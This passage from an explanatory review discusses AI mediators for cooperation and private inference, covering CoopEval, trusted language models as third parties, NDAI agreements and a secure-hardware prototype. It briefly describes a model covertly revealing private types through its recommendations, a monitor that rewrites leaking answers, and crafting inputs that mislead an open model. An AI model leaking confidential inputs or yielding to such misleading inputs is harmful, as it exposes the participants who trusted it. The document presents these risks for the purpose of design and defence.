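If agents are willing to trust a program on secure hardware, that program could be the mediator. This works even with two agents and doesn't need a long conversation. Abraham and colleagues object that changing groups may not have time to hire a mediator, but this objection is weaker if any group can start the program and check it for itself. The agents still have to trust the hardware, and if it fails, it may expose everyone's information at once.

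Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) say *CoopEval* is the first study to test mediators with language model agents. They compared mediators with repeated play, reputations and contracts in four games, using six models. Without any of these mechanisms, the models consistently defected. Mediators and contracts were the most effective at producing cooperation.

However, these mediators act on behalf of players who delegate to them. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used in *CoopEval*, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3. Suppose a mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate, but defects for a player who delegates alone. If one player delegates, the other then gets at most 1 by refusing, instead of 2. A mediator that only recommends actions couldn't achieve this. The games also have no private types, so the results support delegation but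 don't test whether a mediator can elicit honest reports.

If the types and actions fit in a table, the mediator can be ordinary software. An AI mediator becomes useful when the private information is a contract, a medical record or an invention. In *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible*, Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025) propose using a language model as the trusted third party. The participants agree on the model, its instructions, and the permitted inputs and outputs. If two people want to know which of them is richer, for example, the model may answer only "first" or "second", so it can't reveal the amounts. It must also retain nothing afterwards.

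In the adviser game, a model restricted to recommending x, y or z could still reveal the type by recommending x after every report of a and z after every report of b. It might be safer for the model to identify the type from the report and for ordinary code to run the lottery.

Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025), several of whom work for an investment firm or cryptocurrency companies, apply the idea in *NDAI Agreements* to an inventor who fears that an investor will steal an invention after seeing it. In their model, AI agents for the two sides examine the invention and bargain inside secure hardware. The hardware releases the invention and the payment only if both agents accept, and otherwise deletes everything. If the invention is worth 100 with the investor's help and 40 without it, the price is 70, so each side gains 30. To limit the damage from errors, the investor's agent has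 a spending cap and the inventor's agent has a right of refusal. For more valuable secrets, the two sides can use secret sharing to split the invention among several hardware providers, but the secret is exposed if enough of them collude.

Duddu and He built a prototype that runs language models on secure hardware. They report that doing the same work with cryptography can take hundreds of seconds per token (a word or part of a word). But secure hardware doesn't stop a model from revealing private information in its answers, so they trained the model not to repeat sensitive inputs and added a monitor to rewrite answers that reveal them. This left little detectable leakage in their tests and reduced the model's performance on other tasks by less than six percentage points. Participants have to trust the hardware manufacturer, and the prototype isn't designed to withstand attacks that infer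 secrets from signals such as timing.

Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that an AI mediator's guarantees are weaker than cryptographic proofs, and that no established standard exists for who should run one. Participants can generally check fully what is running on secure hardware only if the model is open, but anyone with a copy of an open model can search in advance for inputs that mislead it.
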